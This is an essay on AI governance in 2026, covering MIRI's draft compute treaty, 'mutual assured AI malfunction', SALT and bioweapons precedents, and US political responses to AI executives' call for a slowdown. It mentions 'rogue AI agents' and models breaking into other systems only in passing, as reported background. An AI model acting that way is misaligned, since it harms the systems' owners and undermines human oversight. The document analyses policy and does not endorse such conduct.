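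The treaty would limit the number of calculations that go into training a model:

- Countries would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 20 times that.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would remain legal under monitoring.
- Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, into registered facilities that inspectors could visit.
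- Research that brought superintelligence closer, or made the treaty harder to verify, would be illegal.

The draft treaty would control AI mainly through chips, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. Inspectors would trace chips from the factory and check what their owners used them for. Research is much harder to police, since a better training method can fit in a notebook. For this, the draft relies on several methods, including intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. Members would respond to violations first with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could eventually sabotage or destroy a data centre.

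MIRI admits that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the world would lose the benefits of more advanced AI. The draft suggests introducing the agreement in stages. MIRI thought it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it in late 2025, but warned that better training methods could weaken it. For example, if researchers learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow models that had previously required 10²⁵.

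MIRI also acknowledges that the political will does not exist. Both governments would have strong reasons to sign if they thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but neither has said anything close to that. The think tank IFP recommends the smaller step of using the existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Inspectors would then have tested tools if the governments changed their minds.

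### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can restrain each other without a treaty. If one country came close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this would deter any country from trying. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

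Sabotage could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, a rival could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and give each other enough information to avoid attacks made in error.

In game theory terms, the threat of sabotage lowers the temptation to race. In RAND's model of two countries, with the payoffs used earlier and a shared risk cost of 1, racing alone gives a country a 70 per cent chance of coming first. If sabotage cut that to 60 per cent, the country would do better to pace along with its rival, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game. This calculation leaves out the harm from the sabotage itself, which might include a war.

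Deterring a rival from building superintelligence differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can wait until after a nuclear attack to retaliate. To stop a rival's superintelligence, it would have to strike before the rival finished, relying on intelligence about the rival's progress. It might act too late if it waited for certainty, or could start a war over an ordinary training run if it acted on a rumour. The threat of a strike would also be less effective against a project that had spread across many sites or copied its model elsewhere.

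Sabotage deterrence and MIRI's treaty both require each country to know where its rival's chips are and roughly what they are doing. Under the treaty, inspectors admitted by the rival would gather this information, whereas deterrence would rely mainly on spies.

### The case for winning first

Many American politicians and commentators reject restraint altogether. RealClearPolicy claims that the United States won the Second World War because it built the atomic bomb first, and the Cold War because it kept building better ones. It argues that winning the AI race would similarly protect Americans from cyberattacks by China, Russia and terrorists. Bessent has said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter".

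Anthropic shares part of this view. It argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads will shape the rules for AI, and that they will keep their advantage in computing power unless they squander it. But Amodei would give up some of the lead to improve safety, whereas Trump wants to preserve all of it.

The history of the atomic bomb supports this case less than its advocates suggest. The American monopoly lasted only four years before the Soviet Union built its own bomb. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, which turned out to be far from a working weapon. Intelligence officers had strong evidence of this by the end of 1944, but the project continued.

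Jeffrey Ding doubts that winning the AI race would be as decisive as Amodei or Trump thinks. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI, he cites his research showing that electricity transformed armies over several decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI spreads the same way, a six-month lead would matter little, and both countries could slow down without losing much. Ding allows that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development. But that possibility is also what most alarms Amodei, so the advantage of leading would grow along with the danger.

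### Two arms-control precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now, yet in 1972 they signed two agreements that had very different outcomes from each other.

The SALT interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's launchers and promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide launchers from them. A joint commission dealt with disputes. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers that it was replacing with new ones on submarines. It admitted the delay to the commission, agreed to hold back new submarines until it had caught up, and finished the work within months. Both countries broadly kept to the limits.

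The other was the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling such weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

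AI resembles missiles in some ways and germs in others.

| | Missile launchers | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can satellites see it? | Yes | No | Large data centres, but not what they are computing |
| Do the same facilities have civilian uses? | No | Yes, such as making vaccines | Yes, nearly all of them |
| Can a country improve it without breaking a numerical limit? | Yes, by fitting more warheads | There was no numerical limit | Yes, by finding better training methods |

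A limit on large data centres could borrow a good deal from SALT. Satellites can find big buildings that use a lot of power, and records of chip sales would help to show what is inside. A joint commission would also be useful, and the new dialogue could grow into one. But SALT made the mistake of capping launchers and not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on chips would likewise push developers towards more efficient training.

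The convention is the better guide to anything that inspectors cannot see from outside, such as new training methods or the amount of research that AI does. A signature without inspection does not show that a state will comply. The Soviet Union hid its programme behind real civilian work, and a state could hide a secret AI project among ordinary commercial computing even more easily. Inspectors would have to enter data centres or fit the chips with devices that record their use. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes drawing on arms control to design checks that still work between rivals with little trust, and involving the United Nations so that the rules do not belong to one bloc.

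Cheating on an AI agreement could also matter more than cheating on the convention did. The Soviet Union broke the convention for nearly two decades without gaining a decisive advantage. A country that secretly trained a much stronger AI might gain one within months, if Amodei and Trump are right about how much the winner of the AI race would gain. Inspectors would therefore have to work fast, as in Gan's model of two countries.

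Of the differences between AI and nuclear arms control, speed is the hardest to overcome. The SALT negotiators first met in November 1969 and signed in May 1972, and missiles changed fairly slowly during those two and a half years. Amodei thinks that the United States is less than a year ahead of China and that AI able to build its own successors may arrive soon.

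## How politicians responded to AI executives acting together

The executives' endorsements on 12 September 2026 were partly a request to Washington, because a speed limit agreed with China would need a president willing to negotiate one, and a limit on American companies would need an act of Congress or at least the government's consent. Within four days, President Trump had rejected a slowdown, Vice President JD Vance had questioned the companies' motives, and House Speaker Mike Johnson had sent the House home without a vote on AI safety. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls that did not limit the pace of AI development.

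### Pressure on politicians before the endorsements

By July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three plans, each modeled on an existing body.

| Executive | Model | How it would work for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency could block the release of a model from the start |
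| Hassabis | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | An industry-funded body under federal oversight would begin with voluntary reviews, which could later become compulsory |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led forum would certify countries and companies, using access to models and markets as leverage |

All three would have given someone outside the companies a say in which models reached the market. They dealt more with the safety of models than with the speed of research.

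Politicians had also begun to act before Amodei's September essay. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026). Jacob Coxon posted his resignation from Anthropic five days later, and Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts the post's views at 165 million.

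At a Democratic fundraiser with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries on 10 September, Barack Obama advised the party to campaign on a plan for AI safety, child protection and the places where jobs would disappear. Mint's *Barack Obama urges Democrats to develop a clear public AI safety plan* reports that he wanted Democrats to carry out the plan if they won back the House, and that he had met Amodei and Altman.

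The next day, Solender (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* that lawmakers were asking Johnson to keep the House in session. In the end, 107 House Democrats sent a letter making this request, according to Stan (2026) in *"Action, not vacation": House Democrats push AI votes*.

Trump had also taken a position, dismissing fears of human extinction on the day Obama spoke (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The executives' endorsements therefore cannot explain why Democrats wanted AI laws or why Trump did not. Politicians were already being influenced by rogue AI agents, Coxon's resignation, an election less than two months away, and local anger over the land, water and electricity that data centres use.

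### Why Trump rejected a slowdown

On 13 September, reporters asked Trump about the executives' call. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who, he said, were raising things that would not happen. Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) adds that he thought winning would itself help deal with the risks.

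Trump went further the next day, calling the concerns "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On social media he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He also argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

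These reasons support different conclusions. If the danger is a hoax, the shared risk is close to zero and a slowdown would achieve nothing even if China joined it. If the worry is losing to China, an agreement that bound both countries could in principle address it. Trump used both arguments within two days, and it is hard to say what evidence would change his mind, because proof that AI was dangerous would weaken only the first argument and proof that China would comply with a limit would weaken only the second.

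His claim about existing powers has some basis. In June his administration used export-control law to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, because it feared users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. According to Axios, officials also intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and admitted in private that a completely hands-off approach was untenable. But the government improvised these decisions for particular models. A company could not rely on them to hold back its rivals, because nobody could predict when the government would use its powers or against whom.

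Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This conflicts with other Republicans' charge that the leaders wanted rules because rules would make them richer.

### Vance and the House leadership

Vance was more measured. He told reporters on 14 September that AI had obvious risks as well as benefits, but that companies "begging the government to regulate them" reminded him of a Trojan horse. He told the New York Post that he would oppose any cartel-like arrangement that protected the companies from antitrust law, according to *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026). He saw no evidence that AI would destroy humanity, and worried more about surveillance and inequality. He was open to working with companies to reduce the risks.

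On the All-In podcast later that week, Vance said everyone he knew thought Amodei was earnest and was not seeking regulatory capture. He still rejected the request. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, as quoted in The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation*. He also complained that Anthropic had built models that could hack other companies and then denied those companies the tools to defend themselves.

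Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) argues that this changed the tone but that Vance's position was in substance the same as Trump's. That is true of the pace of AI development, which neither man offered to limit. But Vance's position leaves more room for other kinds of action. A politician who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to punish a company for an accident. Blaze Media's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026) reports that Vance told Deace, a broadcaster, that the answer was to hold technology companies accountable.

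Johnson also told the companies to act for themselves. On 15 September he said Congress was prepared, because a bipartisan task force had published a 273-page report on AI in December 2024. Moments later he said nobody in Congress knew what a law should look like, because lawmakers were not inside the frontier labs and lacked the latest information. Shutt, in *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*, quotes his conclusion about the executives: "If they want to slow it down, they should."

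The House adjourned the next day until after the election. Jeffries accused Republicans of abandoning their responsibility to legislate on AI. But Johnson had already cancelled votes for the last two weeks of September so that members could campaign, so the early departure was not mainly about AI. CBS News reported in *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms* that members had proposed many AI bills without agreeing on any of them.

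Support for restraint crossed party lines outside the leadership. Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon attended a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington that week, along with lawmakers from both parties.

### David Sacks's dare

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was formerly Trump's AI czar, advised Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his reply, which was more detailed than anything Trump, Vance or Johnson said.

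Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow AI down without anyone's permission because they had a duopoly at the frontier and, by their own account, a widening lead. He said they did not need an antitrust exemption that would let them form a cartel, an approval process that replaced product liability (the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause), or evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier. He wrote that slowing down was also good business, because customers wanted reliable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the two companies to huge lawsuits.

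Some of this fits the formal models, in which a company needs less trust when fewer rivals have to hold back, and a large lead lets it slow down without being overtaken. But Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's closest rivals, so a lead over everyone else does not protect either of them from the other. If one slowed down alone, it would still risk losing first place.

Sacks answered that the two companies should simply "agree not to build" superintelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about a cartel, because such a private agreement would carry the same antitrust risk as a cap on training.

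The point about lawsuits and customers is stronger. If caution is profitable, a company should be careful whatever its rivals do, and there is no dilemma. That probably holds for some precautions, such as securing the systems in which models are tested, but it holds less well for the speed of research. Customers cannot punish a company for a model they have never used. Courts can award damages only after somebody has been harmed, and no company could pay them if the harm were as large as Amodei fears.

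Sacks promised that companies that slowed down voluntarily would earn goodwill for the next conversation about regulation. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a voluntary six-week training delay. The next day, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, cited the delay but still described Amodei's proposals as a plan to put his associates in control of American AI. The blog does not represent the administration, but the post shows that the delay did not persuade every sceptic.

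### From the state dinner to the accord

The White House accord began with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had not joined the call for a slowdown. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to his conversation with Johnson when they sat next to each other at the state dinner for Xi Jinping on 24 September. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent a draft to other executives. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text and that Huang gathered support for it.

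Both men disagreed with Amodei about pace. Huang rejected calls for a pause, and Zuckerberg thought each company should set its own speed. 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng* reports, citing Politico, that Zuckerberg had also opposed a regulator modelled on FINRA, an idea Hassabis had proposed, in a phone call with Trump in August.

Trump meanwhile became friendlier. He had dinner with Amodei on 27 September, less than two weeks after mocking him online. Two days later he hosted a lunch for the heads of the main technology companies, where he saw "a lot of commonality in the room" (Huo, 2026, *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*). He called the resulting accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). He also said he was considering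 a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

None of this changed Trump's position on speed. On the day of the accord he promised to "never stifle" AI, as The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports, and he called self-regulation the best approach. In Ireland he had already allowed for guardrails, so he could sign the accord without contradicting what he had said there.

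It is also unclear how much the executives' endorsements contributed to the accord. The promise to stop models from hacking other systems followed incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI had paused training nine days before the lunch. The day before the lunch, it said it had delayed its latest model because its researchers had safety concerns. With an election five weeks away, the White House had reason to announce something about AI safety regardless of Amodei's essay.

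### What the companies promised

The accord is about 300 words long. IANS, an Indian news agency, quotes much of it. Companies that develop frontier models promise four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that stop them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
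- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time, but the companies promised to adopt them either way.

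Six executives signed alongside Trump: Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times. The accord has no legal force, penalties or timetable. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) points out that it also gives little detail on how the audits would work.

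None of the four layers limits how fast a company can do research. A company could double its pace and still comply fully, as long as it monitored its models and reported to its board.

| Amodei's September plan | The accord |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with permanent, employee-like access | An external auditor or evaluator, with no required level of access |
| Common standards and limits on speed for companies in democracies | Regular meetings about standards and best practices |
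| Regulation that also covers companies unwilling to cooperate | Possible laws at some later time |
| Negotiations with authoritarian states | No provision |

In return, the accord gained commitments to outside audits from the heads of Meta and Nvidia, which had opposed a coordinated slowdown. Its promises also do not depend on what competitors do, unlike the pause clauses that Anthropic and OpenAI had rewritten over the previous two years.

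The companies could accept the agreement because it required little of them. An agreement that everyone must sign can require only what its least willing member will accept, and in this case the least willing members helped write it. The regular meetings might eventually give the companies a place to discuss the pace of development, although their lawyers would probably advise them to avoid the subject without a waiver.

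### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture well before the September essay. In October 2025 he blamed its "fear-mongering" for a wave of state laws that he said were harming start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. The Decoder reported both statements in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

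The conservative case in 2026 began with the argument that the costs of audits are hardest on small companies, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does and so would fall more heavily on the leading companies. Townhall's column on regulatory capture noted that Amodei's September essay asked for audits and did not mention liability. It added that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years.

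Conservative critics also questioned the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, was not truly independent of Anthropic. It reported that part of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Townhall predicted that if Congress created an approval process, nonprofits with the same donors would supply its experts and METR would supply the evaluators.

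Karpf, writing from the left, believes Amodei is sincere but expects the same result. He asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that matching the pay of Anthropic's engineers would require money from people with a stake in the industry, while evaluators who earned a fifth as much would soon apply for jobs at the company they were examining. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

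Left and right disagree about the remedy. Sacks wants to rely on lawsuits, customers and the companies' own restraint. Karpf wants government enforcement, and cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much more aggressive. Only Karpf's remedy could help with a race, because a government can bind every company at once.

A charge about motives is hard to test directly, but it does suggest what companies would do if they mainly wanted protection from competitors.

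| What capture would predict | What happened |
|---|---|
| Leaders back rules that burden small rivals | Anthropic backed California's SB 53, whose framework rule exempts smaller developers |
| Leaders ask for protection from lawsuits | Amodei wrote in November that obeying an AI law should not give a company such protection |
| Leaders choose their own examiners | Anthropic and OpenAI both did |
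| Leaders want compulsory audits for everyone | OpenAI called for national safety rules, but a New York legislator accused it of fighting audit requirements in several states |
| Leaders will not slow down unless their rivals must | Anthropic delayed one training run by at least six weeks |

Anthropic's critics have a good case on the choice of evaluators, but the rest of the evidence against the company is weaker than they suggest. OpenAI's record suggests a different kind of self-interest. A company might lobby against audits because it found them inconvenient, but not if it wanted them as a barrier to newcomers.

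The argument about costs also fits start-ups better than it fits Meta, the rival that Townhall considered most exposed. By the column's figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic and OpenAI had never made an annual profit, so Meta could afford audits more easily than either. A rule requiring approval before release might still hurt Meta more, because it publishes the weights of some models and cannot take them back if a regulator later changes its mind.

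A rule that benefits the companies that asked for it may still make people safer. The blog Malone News warns of regulatory capture by comparing AI regulation to the Meat Inspection Act of 1906. The big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. They persuaded Congress to make taxpayers pay for the inspectors, and their smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements. But the law was also one of the first major American food-safety laws, and meat eaters had reason to want it regardless of what the packers gained.

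An agreement that helps its members is also more likely to last, and in the formal models even selfish companies want rules that bind everyone. The fact that Amodei would profit from a speed limit is therefore weak evidence about whether the limit is a good idea. Better evidence comes from details such as who appoints and pays the evaluators and whether small developers are exempt.

If capture means an industry shaping its own rules, the accord is a clearer case than Amodei's essay. The head of one company covered by the accord drafted it, the head of another recruited the signatories, and the government adopted it without adding penalties. Sacks worries most about rules that keep newcomers out of the market, which the accord does not do. But it did help the companies avoid stricter rules, and the administration signed it even though its allies had warned about capture.

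### Public worry about AI

An NBC News poll found that 70 per cent of Americans were more worried than excited about AI, according to El Diario NY's *Obama pide a los demócratas convertir la regulación de la IA* (2026). This helps explain why politicians in both parties wanted to be seen doing something. But the poll does not show that 70 per cent wanted AI to slow down, because someone can worry about AI and still want the United States to build it before China does, or may worry mainly about jobs, children or electricity bills.

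General worry also doesn't show whom people trust to set the pace. A voter who distrusts AI companies might be more alarmed to hear their leaders ask for limits, or might suspect a trick, as Vance did. To measure the effect of the endorsements, a pollster would have to tell a random half of a sample about them and then ask everyone the same question about slowing down. Comparing polls from before and after 12 September would not be enough, because Coxon's resignation, Trump's attacks and new reports of rogue agents all reached the public within a few weeks.

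### The midterm elections and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue and says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. These subjects were close to the ones Obama had recommended and did not include the pace of frontier research.

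The AI policy publication Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI seemed to have decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour stricter safety rules did well. This may have made politicians less afraid of the industry's money, but it is weak evidence that voters rewarded support for AI safety, because Democrats won almost everywhere that year and a group's success depended heavily on which party's candidates it had backed.

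Federal regulators began investigating the companies in the summer, so the investigation was not a response to the September endorsements. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the commission wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

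The commission is relying on its existing power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, much as Khan had recommended. It cannot use that power to limit how fast the whole industry develops AI, but it could treat a broken safety promise as deception, as California does in its suit against OpenAI.

WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Johnson and Sacks both said in September that they did not know what was happening inside the labs, and the hearings and subpoenas could provide that information. An executive who lies to Congress can go to prison, so testimony about training plans would be more credible to a rival than a post on social media. Committees could also ask for the computing records and original training schedules that would show whether a company had slowed down.

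Legislation will be harder. According to Transformer, a strong AI law has become much more likely, but Trump would have to sign it, or two thirds of both houses, including many Republicans, would have to override his veto. Democrats also disagree about what they want. Sanders's ban, Amodei's proposed waits before companies use new models for research, and a law on chatbots and children would all count as AI safety, but only the first two would slow frontier AI development. Vance's demand for accountability suggests that liability and incident reporting could attract some Republican votes. A limit on the pace of development would require Trump to abandon the argument he made in Ireland, or Congress to attach the limit to a bill he would be unwilling to veto.
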